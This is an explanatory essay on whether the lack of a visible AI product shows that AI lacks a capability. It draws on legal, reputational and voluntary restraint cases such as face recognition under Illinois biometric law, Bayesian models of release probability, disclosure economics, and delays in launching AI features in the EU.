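# Inferring what AI can do from the absence of products

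## From a working capability to a product people can see

A company can build an artificial intelligence (AI) technology without releasing it. People often conclude that AI cannot yet do something because no app, website or device does it, and they are only sometimes right. In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a technology conference that the company had developed face recognition, although the public had no such tool. Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quotes him as saying, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it."

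Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. If AI could do X, somebody would be offering a product that does X.
2. Nobody is offering one.
3. So AI cannot do X.

The argument is valid, meaning that anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. Premise 2 is usually easy to check. The trouble is premise 1, which combines several claims, though it sounds like common sense about markets. Before people see a product, the system has to work in the laboratory and be reliable and cheap enough to sell. Someone has to want it, the law has to allow it, and the developer has to decide to release it. Outsiders then have to notice that it exists. The absence of a visible product therefore shows only that at least one of these conditions was not met, and outsiders can't tell which from the absence alone.

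### What it means for a system to work

A *capability* is something an AI system can do when competently set up and asked, whether or not anyone is allowed to use it.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities from one model to another, offers a formal version. Take a set Q of similar tasks and a set P of ways of putting them to the model, and score each answer with a measure m. The model has the capability if its average score reaches a baseline τ:

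$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \ge \tau$$

The result must also hold up under small changes in wording, so one lucky demonstration does not qualify. The paper distinguishes *latent* abilities, which a user can bring out with better prompts or by steering the model's internal activity, from *absent* ones, which the model can acquire only through more training. A latent ability is still a capability, since a competent person could get it out of the model today.

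This makes inability hard to establish even for someone who can test the model. The average depends on which prompts go into P, and a tester who writes bad prompts can record a failure where someone else would have succeeded. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies run in-house, acknowledges that even with a formal testing framework that could uncover hidden abilities, failing to find an ability may not show that it is missing. Someone who reasons from the absence of a product has even less evidence, because they have never used the model.

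### Where the chain breaks

*Market absence* means that no product or public service offers a given capability at a given time and place. A capability can be absent from the market even when the system that has it is on sale. For example, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying AI model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organizations have to apply to use Mythos.

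Many systems that work in the laboratory are not good enough to sell. In his lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products." Part of the gap arises because errors compound over many steps. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time, if the mistakes are independent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that 24 months of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Models that were much more accurate still gave different results from run to run, did worse when prompts were reworded, and often failed to predict when they were likely to succeed. Newer models may do better, but buyers will still care about more than the average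 score. A system can also stall at this stage because it costs too much to run or because few people want what it does.

*Restraint* means keeping a system off the market even though it works well enough and customers are waiting. It comes in three kinds, depending on the reason.

*Legal restraint* means that a product is unavailable because of the law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later it cut off every customer because the US government had ordered it to block foreign nationals on national security grounds (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic shut them out too, to be sure of complying. A legal restraint can therefore affect more people than the order covers. The model was back by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government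 standoff*), and there is no reason to think it had lost its abilities while it was unavailable.

*Reputational restraint* means withholding a capability because of the public reaction the developer expects. Google's face recognition is the standard case. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* links the decision to withhold it to widespread complaints about how the company had handled privacy in earlier launches.

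In *voluntary restraint*, the reason is the developer's own policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, records that staff began using a first version on February 24, 2026. The company announced the model on April 7 but declined to make it generally available, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave a small group of partners access for defensive work. A footnote adds that the company's written safety policy did not require this decision, so "policy" here includes one-off judgments as well as standing rules.

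In practice the kinds overlap. In Bobby Allyn's radio report *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*, the reporter Kashmir Hill recalls that Schmidt also thought face search was too dangerous in the wrong hands, which sounds more like voluntary restraint than fear of bad press. Fear of scandal and fear of doing harm lead executives to the same decision, and they may not know themselves which weighed more.

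Developers can have commercial reasons for holding back too. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20 percent expected a public release. An internal model could speed up its owner's research while rivals had no access to it. One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it internal, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs. These are the guesses of 20 people, but if the last one is right, even the products on sale will be less capable than their developers' best models.

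The final step, noticing, differs from the rest because the product may well exist without the observer knowing about it. Anyone who watched only Google and Meta could easily have missed PimEyes, a face-search website developed by two hackers in Poland. Systems that a company uses only in-house are harder to see. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list the ways outsiders learn about a released system: its entry on the market, user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. Internal use produces none of these, so a model can do valuable work every day without leaving a public trace.

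Researchers disagree somewhat over what to call such models. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls this definition too narrow and applies the term to any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure. It prefers the term *unreleased models* for those available only to their developer. "Unreleased" is the more useful word for reasoning from absence because it identifies the models that outsiders cannot try. The paper also warns that the abilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess.

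### Three claims that an absence might support

When a capability really is missing from the market, people draw at least three different conclusions and switch between them without noticing.

The most modest conclusion to draw from a missing product is that the public cannot get the capability. The absence supports this almost directly, since the two are nearly the same fact. To conclude that a particular company lacks the capability, one also has to believe that the company would have shipped the product by now if it could. To conclude that nobody has it, one has to believe the same about every capable developer at once. If a single law or fear keeps ten companies from releasing a product, their ten absences may be worth little more than one as evidence.

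In 2011 the public had no face search service, but Google had a working system, and anyone with the right software could do a rougher version of the same thing. *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014) describes an experiment, first presented in 2011, that used an off-the-shelf program to match about 31 percent of 93 volunteers on a college campus to Facebook photos. Similarly, as Allyn points out, large technology companies had developed chatbots in their laboratories for years but released them only after OpenAI, then a smaller startup, released ChatGPT.

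A tool may be banned in one country and legally available in another. Someone in the first country who concludes from its absence that nobody can build it would be wrong, and could find the tool in use by traveling to the second.

### Who relies on the inference, and what mistakes cost

Skeptics of AI openly argue from the absence of products. In September 2025 the programmer Mike Judge disputed the claim that AI coding tools had made developers extraordinarily productive. If they had, he asked, "where is the flood of shovelware?", meaning low-quality software produced in bulk. Justin Searls (2025) replied in *I've got your shovelware right here* that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when Searls thought the tools became worth using.

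Later figures favor Searls on the timing and suggest that Judge may have looked a few months too early. 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* reports that submissions of new apps to Apple's store fell 46 percent between 2016 and 2024, and that the number of new apps then grew 30 percent in 2025, to nearly 600,000. TechSpot (2026) reports that submissions had doubled by the middle of 2026, which put the store on course for more than a million new apps that year, against a previous record of 890,000. These figures don't quite refute Judge, because he was asking about developers and TechSpot attributes the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience. The tools could plainly produce apps, but a count of apps doesn't measure whether they made professionals faster.

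Regulators rely on the inference less openly, through the design of their rules. Product law tends to impose duties when something enters the market, on the assumption that the risk comes from outside use. A regulator who waits for a product may therefore learn of a dangerous capability long after its developer started using it. Kwon and Casper found this pattern in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress that would be enforced only when a company released a system externally. Officials could demand code and model weights (the trained parameters), but they would already have to know which company to ask. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers internal use and requires regular summaries of it, but gives the state no independent way to check them. Drug companies, by contrast, have to submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration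 before testing begins.

Investors face the same problem. When Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026, Martin wrote, the ban raised questions among investors about whether the company could keep its technological edge. The legal risk was real, but the ban was not evidence that the models were weak. A government that fears a model's misuse presumably believes the model is capable. Investors who assume a company lacks an ability because it has no product to show for it will undervalue companies that are holding something back.

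Evaluators can test only the AI systems they have access to. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the public learns about the capabilities of released systems at or soon after release, but it is unclear whether companies assess their internal systems in the same way. Published scores therefore describe the models that evaluators could test, though readers easily take them as a measure of what AI can do. Forecasters who rely on these scores and date each capability by its first product will date some of them years late. When a restraint is lifted and a product suddenly appears, they may mistake the change of policy for a sudden technical advance.

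It is also a mistake to assume that developers are hiding every missing product, because then no absence could count against the belief. This assumption leads forecasters to predict products that never arrive, investors to pay for secret systems that do not exist, and regulators to waste time looking for them. Hiding a capability is also hard. Participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* named several forces that push capabilities into the open, including the pressure to make money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. Where these forces are strong and neither law nor fear holds developers back, a long silence from many of them is a good reason to suspect that the capability does not work yet.

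## How much the absence of a product should change a belief

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how far a missing product should lower the probability that a capability exists. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1. Write C for "the capability exists" and A for "no product is visible." Then

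$$\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(\text{not } C \mid A)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after checking the market. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before checking. P(A | not C) is 1, because nobody can sell a working product without the capability. The size of the update therefore depends only on P(A | C), the probability of seeing no product even though the capability exists. The smaller this probability is, the more the absence lowers the odds that the capability exists.

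Suppose someone thinks a capability is as likely to exist as not, and that if it existed, there would be a one in four chance of seeing no product. If they then see no product, their odds that it exists should fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent.

By this rule, a missing product lowers the probability of C unless P(A | C) equals 1, as it would under a ban that everyone obeyed. The popular maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is strictly true only in that case, though in others the drop may be too small to matter.

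### Several developers with one shared reason for silence

The *release probability*, r, is the chance that a developer who has a capability would have a visible product with it by now. If n developers all have the capability and decide independently, each has a chance of 1 − r of showing nothing, and the chance that all of them show nothing is

$$P(A \mid C) = (1-r)^n$$

With five developers and r = 0.5, this comes to about 0.031. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the capability existed should lower that to about 3 percent.

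This result depends on the developers having separate reasons for what they do. *Common restraint* is a law, norm or fear that holds back all capable developers at once. Let q be the probability that one is in force. If it is, a product is certain to be missing. If it is not, the developers decide independently as before:

$$P(A \mid C) = q + (1-q)(1-r)^n$$

With q = 0.3, meaning a 30 percent chance that one obstacle was blocking everybody, the calculation for the same five developers gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.031, or about 0.32. That change alone raises the posterior to 24 percent, eight times its previous value.

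The table shows the posterior probability of the capability for different numbers of developers, starting from 50 percent and with r = 0.5.

| Capable developers | No common restraint (q = 0) | 30 percent chance of common restraint (q = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 39% |
| 2 | 20% | 32% |
| 5 | 3% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23% |
| No limit | 0% | 23% |

In the right-hand column, going from five developers to ten makes almost no difference. Adding developers shrinks (1 − r)^n toward zero but does not change q, because a restraint that stops five companies would also stop the next five. P(A | C) therefore cannot fall below q, and with even prior odds the posterior cannot fall below q/(1 + q), which is 23 percent here.

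Only a developer outside the restraint can push the belief below this floor. Suppose the restraint applies to three of the five companies, while the other two operate in a country without the law or don't care about the scandal. P(A | C) becomes 0.3875 × 0.25, or about 0.097, and the posterior falls from 24 percent to 9 percent. A forecaster would learn more from those two companies than from any number of additional companies under the same restraint. The q term is meant for cases like face search, where one fear restrained several large companies while small ones went ahead.

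Lowering r to account for common restraint can make the posterior far too low. In the example with q = 0.3, each developer's overall chance of releasing is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. Treating the five as independent with r = 0.35 gives a posterior of 10 percent, less than half the correct figure. A forecaster can estimate every company's chance of release correctly and still get a badly wrong answer by multiplying the chances of non-release as if they were independent.

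The result also depends on the prior. If someone was 90 percent sure that the capability exists, perhaps from reading convincing laboratory results, their confidence would fall to 22 percent with no common restraint and to 74 percent with q = 0.3. Two people with different priors can therefore reasonably disagree about the capability after seeing the same empty market.

### How long the product has been missing

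A developer who acquired a capability last week has barely had time to build anything, so r has to grow with time. The simplest model gives each developer a constant rate of release, λ:

$$r(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here t is the time since the developer acquired the capability. With λ at about 0.69 per year, r is 0.056 after one month, 0.5 after one year, as in the example above, and 0.875 after three years.

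For five independent developers, the chance that none has released a product is then e^(−5λt), which is 75 percent after a month, 3 percent after a year and 0.003 percent after three years. A month without a product should lower someone's belief from 50 percent to about 43 percent. Three years should convince them that the developers did not have the capability at the start of the period, unless common restraint is a possibility. If the probability of common restraint, q, is 0.3, the belief should fall to 45 percent after a month, 24 percent after one year and 23 percent after three. Most of the change comes in the first year, and further waiting adds little unless the restraint is likely to end, in which case q should also fall with time.

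The absence of a product counts as evidence only from the date the developers acquired the capability, which outsiders don't know. People who say "we've been waiting three years for this" often overlook that. Three years without a product is strong evidence against the idea that the capability existed all along, but only the last month counts against the idea that developers acquired it a month ago. Suppose the five developers, if they have the capability at all, acquired it together at some moment in the past three years, with every moment equally likely. Averaging over the possible dates gives P(A | C) of about 0.096 when there is no common restraint. The posterior is 9 percent, thousands of times higher than if the whole three years counted.

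A constant release rate is also a simplification. Turning a laboratory system into a product takes time, so the chance of release is probably close to zero at first and rises later. That makes a short absence even weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### What the formula takes for granted

The most important assumption is that all n developers have the capability. The formula compares a world in which everyone has it with a world in which nobody does, but often only some developers have it. If only one of the five has it, the other four could not have released a product, so the lack of one from them is no evidence about the fifth. The factor is then 0.5 and the posterior 33 percent, instead of 3 percent. If the number of capable developers is equally likely to be anything from one to five, the posterior is about 16 percent. This matters most at the frontier, where one company may be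 months ahead of the rest. Counting every well-known AI company as a capable developer makes an absence look far more conclusive than it is.

The formula also gives every developer the same r. When they differ, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) and so on, and the developer most likely to release affects the result most. Silence from one developer who would release with probability 0.9 is stronger evidence than silence from three who would each release with probability 0.5.

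Setting P(A | not C) to 1 assumes that nobody mistakes a fake product for a real one. A company can advertise an ability that its product lacks, so an apparent product needs checking before anyone concludes that AI has the ability. If few people hear of a real product, others may wrongly conclude that AI lacks the ability, which is why the definition of r specifies a *visible* product.

### Silent historians and silent toads

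Historians call this reasoning an "argument from silence" and have long debated it. The argument is that if an event had happened, some writer would have mentioned it, and no writer did, so it probably did not happen. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes how the philosopher Timothy McGrew tests such arguments. He asks how likely it is that the writer would have noticed the event, that a writer who noticed it would have recorded it, and that the record would have survived for modern historians to find.

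The three probabilities multiply, so modest doubts about each one compound. If each is 0.9, the silence raises someone's confidence that the event did not happen from 50 percent to 79 percent. If each is 0.67, the silence raises it only to 59 percent.

The release probability, r, also comes from multiplying several probabilities, because a capability has to get through every step between the laboratory and public notice. With five steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, r is only 0.59. People who estimate r by asking only "wouldn't they sell it if they could?" will tend to set it too high.

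Milstead applies the method to the Victorian critic Walter Richard Cassels, who argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Cassels's evidence was that the church historian Eusebius never mentions Papias referring to them. The theologian J. B. Lightfoot objected that this inference relies on two silences, Papias's about the Gospels and Eusebius's about Papias. Papias would have to notice, record and preserve the fact, and then Eusebius would have to do the same, which makes six probabilities instead of three. If each is 0.95, a 50 percent belief that Papias did not know the Gospels rises to 79 percent, but if each is 0.6, it hardly changes. Someone who doubts a capability because they have never read about a product is relying on a similar double silence, since journalists also have to notice the product and think it worth a story.

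An absence can also rule out one explanation but not another. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) uses the example of the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze," in which a dog does nothing during the night. Holmes concludes that the visitor was someone the dog knew, not that nobody came. With five developers and q = 0.3, the missing product similarly counts against the explanation that the developers have the capability and are free to sell it, but hardly at all against the explanation that they have it and something is stopping them all. If the capability does exist, the chance that common restraint explains the missing product is about 93 percent.

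Nobody can look up the right values of r and q. Historians face the same difficulty, and Milstead recommends trying the highest and lowest probabilities that a reasonable person could accept. For five developers with no shared obstacle, raising r from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the posterior from 14 percent to 0.2 percent. When q is 0.3, the same change in r lowers it only from 29 percent to 23 percent. With r at 0.5, raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the posterior from 11 percent to 34 percent. So once several developers are involved, it is usually better to work out whether they share an obstacle than to refine the estimate of each company's chance of release.

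Ecologists have gone further than historians, because they can repeat their observations and measure the probability of missing something. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, wanted to know what fraction of a set of sites a species lives in when surveyors sometimes fail to find it. Let ψ be the probability that the species is present at a site, and p_t the probability of detecting it on visit t if it is there. The probability of T visits that all find nothing is

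$$\psi \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t) + (1-\psi)$$

The first term covers sites where the animals are present but every visit misses them, and the second covers sites without them. The calculation for n silent developers is the same, with the capability in place of the species' presence and each developer, with its own chance of revealing the capability, in place of a visit.

In the field study, volunteers in Maryland listened for calling frogs and toads for three minutes at a time after sundown. They heard American toads at least once at 10 of 29 wetlands, or 34 percent. The model estimated that toads were living at about 49 percent, though this figure is rough, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. It implies that toads were living at roughly four of the 19 wetlands where nobody heard any, even though volunteers visited the average site about nine times. For spring peepers, a small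 frog, the model raised the figure only from 83 to 85 percent, because anyone who visited repeatedly during the season was likely to hear them.

MacKenzie and colleagues estimated the detection probability from repeated visits to the same wetlands. Where volunteers heard toads on some visits but not others, toads were present throughout, so the silent visits show how often a listener misses them. The equivalent for AI is to collect capabilities that developers are now known to have had, and count how many had led to a released product after one year, two years and so on. That gives a better estimate of r than intuition does.

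MacKenzie and colleagues warn against trusting an estimate that a species is almost everywhere when the chance of detection on each visit is below about 0.15 and there are fewer than seven visits. With so little data, it is hard to distinguish an empty site from one where every visit missed the animals. A forecaster faces a similar problem with three developers who rarely release anything. The model also fitted the peeper data much better when it allowed detection to vary with temperature. If frogs stay quiet in the cold, hearing none on five freezing nights is much weaker evidence of absence than hearing none on five nights with different weather. Similarly, the lack of a product from five companies is weaker evidence if they all operate under the same law.

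The 2002 model assumes that no site gains or loses the species during the survey. This assumption fails when a capability arrives partway through a three-year wait. A later paper, *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction*, drops the assumption and estimates the rates at which a species moves into and disappears from sites. A forecaster likewise needs to ask both whether a capability has arrived and when it might have.

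In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, Brewer criticizes what he calls the Probabilistic View, on which an absence counts as evidence when finding something was highly expected. Fossil hunters and geologists rarely expect to find any particular thing, yet they routinely reason from absences. If a search has only a one in ten chance of turning up a fossil of a species that really existed, an empty search multiplies the odds that the species existed by 0.9, which barely changes them. Brewer proposes that such arguments are justified instead because they give researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses.

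His objection doesn't make the arithmetic wrong. An absence that multiplies the odds by 0.9 is still weak evidence, however useful it is for planning research. But the objection also suggests using the absence as a reason to check whether a law forbids the product, whether any company has described a working system, and what happened to similar products. The answers will often be more informative than the absence itself.

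### Why companies usually reveal what they have

Silence is informative when the people who know something would gain by speaking. *Silent Signals*, a post on Bet On It by the economist Bryan Caplan, gives the example of a child who claims to know where another child lives but won't give the address, so the other child concludes that the first doesn't know. A company with a working capability usually has better reasons than the child to prove it, since a product brings in revenue and a convincing demonstration can attract investors and staff. In a competitive market, a rival may also release first if the company waits.

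Economists have a stronger version of this argument, called unravelling, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published in 1981. Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who knows things about a product that the buyer does not. He can hide information but cannot lie, because the buyer can check whatever he reports. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase.

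Suppose five companies each have an AI system, and the systems are worth $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 to a customer. Each company knows what its own system is worth and can prove it for free. Customers know the five values but not which company has which.

1. If every company stays silent, customers will pay the average, $60, for any of the systems. The company with the $100 system can do better by proving its value, so it does.
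2. The four silent systems are now worth $50 on average. The company with the $80 system therefore speaks up.
3. The average of the remaining three is $40, so the company with the $60 system speaks up.
4. The average of the last two is $30, and the company with the $40 system speaks up.
5. Only the $20 system is left, and customers know what it is worth without being told.

Each company that discloses what it can do makes silence look worse for the others. Eventually, customers can safely assume the worst about any company that says nothing, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism." If AI companies behaved this way, r would be close to 1 and the common inference from missing products would be sound. With r = 0.95, even a single company's silence would lower a 50 percent belief that it has the capability to below 5 percent.

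Real markets often fall short of this. Dranove and Jin's *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* (2010) lists eight assumptions behind unravelling, including that disclosure is free, that sellers know their own quality and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Restaurants have usually kept their hygiene reports private until regulators made them publish. If customers don't know that a report exists, or don't think about why they haven't seen it, a restaurant loses nothing by hiding a bad one.

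Several other exceptions in Dranove and Jin's survey have likely counterparts in AI. A seller at full capacity gains little from proving its quality, which is one reason some teaching hospitals have been reluctant to support public report cards. Similarly, an AI company without enough chips to serve more customers may see little point in launching another product. Cigarette makers avoided disclosing long-term harms even when their brands were less harmful than others, because the information would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. An AI developer might likewise keep quiet about a frightening ability for fear of prompting new rules for the whole industry. Every rival has the same reason to keep quiet, so this reason belongs in q.

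Competition does not always raise r. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several parties who can each disclose verifiable information at a cost. Under some conditions, each party discloses less when the others disclose more, and adding parties can leave the person they are trying to inform worse off. If product releases work like this, r falls as n rises. Suppose that doubling the number of developers from five to ten cuts r from 0.5 to 0.25. The chance that all of them stay silent then rises from about 3.1 percent to 5.6 percent, so their silence is weaker evidence, even with no common restraint.

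### When disclosure is costly or outsiders are unsure

The first classic exception to unravelling arises when disclosure has a cost. Dranove and Jin credit Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982) with showing that only sellers above some threshold of quality will then disclose. Robert Verrecchia (1983) applied the idea to managers deciding what to tell investors. Suppose each of the five companies must pay $15 to prove what its system is worth. The top three still gain by paying. The company with the $40 system would keep $25 if it paid, but would get $30, the average of the last two, if it stayed silent. It therefore stays silent, and the unravelling stops. At a cost of $35, the unravelling stops after the $100 system, because the next company would keep $45 if it paid and get $50 if it stayed silent. Verrecchia found that a higher fixed cost raises the threshold, according to the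 summary in Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001).

Restraint fits this model because a fine, a scandal or a breach of the company's own safety policy is a cost of release, and r is low when the cost is high. Zhu, in slides on Verrecchia's paper, adds that the cost may shrink with time, which would lower the threshold too. The same could happen with a capability that a company is holding back. A product that would have caused outrage one year may cause little the next, especially if a rival has released one first and taken most of the criticism. In that case r grows because release has become safer, even if the technology has not changed.

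The analogy fails on which companies stay silent. Verrecchia's cost is the same for every company, so those with the best systems still reveal them and those with weaker systems stay silent. With restraint, the cost can be highest for the most capable system, because an accurate tool for finding strangers or breaking into computers alarms people more than one that often fails. Suppose four of the companies can prove what their systems are worth for free, but the company with the $100 system would lose $60 in lawsuits and bad publicity by doing so. That company stays silent. So do the companies with the $20 and $40 systems, since customers now value a silent company's system at about $53, the average of the three. Because the silent group includes the best system as well as the two worst, a customer who assumes that a silent company has a poor system will sometimes be badly wrong.

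Ronald Dye (1985) identified the second exception, which arises when outsiders don't know whether a firm has anything to disclose. Milgrom had already noted that his own result needs a buyer who can tell when the seller is holding something back. Suppose disclosure is free again, but the example now includes five more companies that have never tested their systems, which customers value at the average of $60. If the tested companies with the $20 and $40 systems stay silent, the seven silent companies' systems are worth about $51 on average. The company with the $40 system therefore does better by keeping quiet. Customers can no longer treat silence as an admission, because many silent companies have nothing to report.

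Outsiders usually can't see which AI companies have built a given capability, so a company that has it and says nothing looks the same as one that never managed to build it. The company itself may not know it has the capability if it has never tested for it. Dranove and Jin describe a related problem in medicine, where a drug company that had to disclose everything it found about side effects might run fewer studies of them.

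Dye's model only partly explains silence under restraint, however. In his model, firms hide bad news and disclose good news. A restrained developer is hiding an ability that many customers would pay for, so it needs another motive, which comes from law, fear of the public or its own policy. Outsiders don't punish the company for its silence because they don't know it could make the product. Madsen and Yousefi, who model how people interpret silence, suggest that it often reflects a conflict between a source's motives. A company has such a conflict if it wants investors to know about its technology but doesn't want regulators to worry about it, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive prevailed.

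These models also differ from the AI market in that they concern information, and a company can reveal that it has a capability without letting anyone use it. Schmidt did this when he said that Google had built face recognition, and Anthropic did it by publishing test results for Claude Mythos Preview while declining to release the model generally. An announcement brings some of the credit with much less legal and public risk, so a company should often be more likely to announce a capability than to release it. If several companies have demonstrated a capability, it exists even if none of them sells it. If there are no papers, demonstrations or boasts either, the case for inability is much stronger, because whatever kept developers from selling the capability would also have to keep them from talking about it. Even then, developers could be keeping an ability secret because it has military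 uses or speeds up their own research.

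## Products held back by law

When a product is on sale in one place but not in another, the developer has the capability, so something else must explain the gap. Comparing places with different laws is a *natural experiment*, the researchers' term for a comparison between two groups that differ in one important respect without anyone having arranged it.

Comparing two places with different laws shows that the law is holding a product back only if the places are otherwise alike. Neighboring American states make a good pair, because people there speak the same language and buy the same phones. The United States and the European Union make a worse pair, because a company may launch late in Europe while it adds support for more languages, and it can then blame the law for the delay.

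### Face recognition in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) has regulated the collection of fingerprints, face scans and similar data since October 3, 2008. The act does not forbid face recognition, but before collecting any of this data, a private company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the data, and must get a written release.

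Companies fear the act because ordinary people can enforce it. Anyone aggrieved by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or for their actual losses if those are higher (FindLaw, *Right of action*). In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can claim damages without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, according to the Illinois State Bar Association. The case involved an amusement park that had scanned a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without telling him or his parent what it would do with the data. The law firm Sidley (2019) expected the ruling to bring more class actions. Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims over its photo-tagging feature, according to the compliance vendor Enzuzo. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one recovery when a company scans them repeatedly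 in the same way, but a company's potential liability still grows with the number of people it scans.

Sony's robot dog, Aibo, recognizes faces with a camera in its nose. Sony (2018) put it on sale in the United States for $2,899.99 but said it was not for sale or use in Illinois. A buyer could sign the release that Illinois law requires for face scans, but the buyer's guests would not have signed one. At $1,000 in damages per person, three guests could cost Sony more than it charged for the dog.

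Illinois was the only state where Sony would not sell its robot dog, Aibo, according to a column by Neil Steinberg on his blog *Every Goddamn Day* (2018). Justin Kay, the lawyer Steinberg interviewed, thought that complying with the state's biometric privacy act was not especially complicated (column summarized in Faegre Drinker, *Want This Cute Robot Dog?*, 2018). Sony may have decided that sales in one state were not worth the trouble. More than five years later, Sony (2024) still excluded Illinois and had added Baltimore, which had banned most private use of face recognition in 2021.

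Google's Arts & Culture app, one of the most popular free apps in the country in January 2018, had a feature that matched a user's selfie to a face in a painting. People in Illinois and Texas could not use the feature, and Google would not really say why, according to CBS News' *Not everyone can snap a selfie with Google's viral Arts & Culture*. Texas also requires consent, but only its attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Washington state had passed a biometric law in 2017, yet Hyperallergic's *Why Google's Art Selfie App Doesn't Work in Texas and Illinois* found that the feature seemed to work there. This may be because Washington's law exempts data generated from photographs.

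Gizmodo reported that Christopher Dore, a lawyer whose firm was suing Facebook over biometric data, thought Google was "being overly cautious." His opinion carries some weight because lawyers who bring these cases usually gain from a broad reading of the law.

Google's Nest home cameras can alert owners to a familiar face, but not in Illinois. The feature works in other US states and in Canada. Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* says that state legislation "may affect" its use in Illinois, "so we've disabled it as a precaution."

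A law on face recognition can also remove features that few people would connect with it. 9to5Google reports that Google Photos lacks two tools in Illinois and Texas, one that answers questions about a user's pictures and another that edits them on request. Both rely on grouping photos by face, which Google does not offer in those states. Someone in Chicago who concluded from their absence that AI can't edit a photo from a spoken instruction would be wrong.

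### Delays in Europe

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its upcoming *multimodal* models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, particularly uncertainty about whether EU privacy law allowed training on Europeans' data. When Meta released the first of these models, Llama 3.2, in September 2024, anyone could download its trained parameters, but the license gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Europeans could still use foreign companies' products built on the model, and could build on Meta's text-only models themselves. Llama 4 came with the same restriction in April 2025.

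Meta planned to offer its multimodal models in the United Kingdom, whose privacy law is almost identical to the EU's, so the wording of the law can't fully explain why Meta held them back in the EU. Meta said it saw less uncertainty about how British regulators would apply their law.

Most of Apple's delays involve a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools for writing, images and notifications, reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones in April 2025. Apple added several European languages around then, so translation may explain part of the wait. Live Translation, which lets AirPods wearers follow a conversation in another language, reached the EU in December 2025, three months after its release elsewhere. Apple attributed that delay to extra engineering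 work to comply with the DMA, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Says AirPods Live Translation Is Coming to the E.U. Next Month*.

iPhone Mirroring, which shows and controls a phone from a Mac, has taken much longer. It isn't an AI feature, but it shows how long doubt about the same law can last. Apple released it in September 2024, and a year later it was still missing from the EU. Apple officials told the French publication Numerama that they were unsure what the DMA required, and AppleInsider reports that the company raised no technological concern.

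The clearest European case is Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt voice assistant. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that the assistant would come to Macs and the Vision Pro headset in the EU, but not to iPhones or iPads. Mayo (2026), in *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*, explains that the Mac and the headset are not covered by the same gatekeeper rules. By October, according to Aymeric (2026), in *Siri AI*, the assistant was answering in French on European Macs but was unavailable on iPhones in the same countries.

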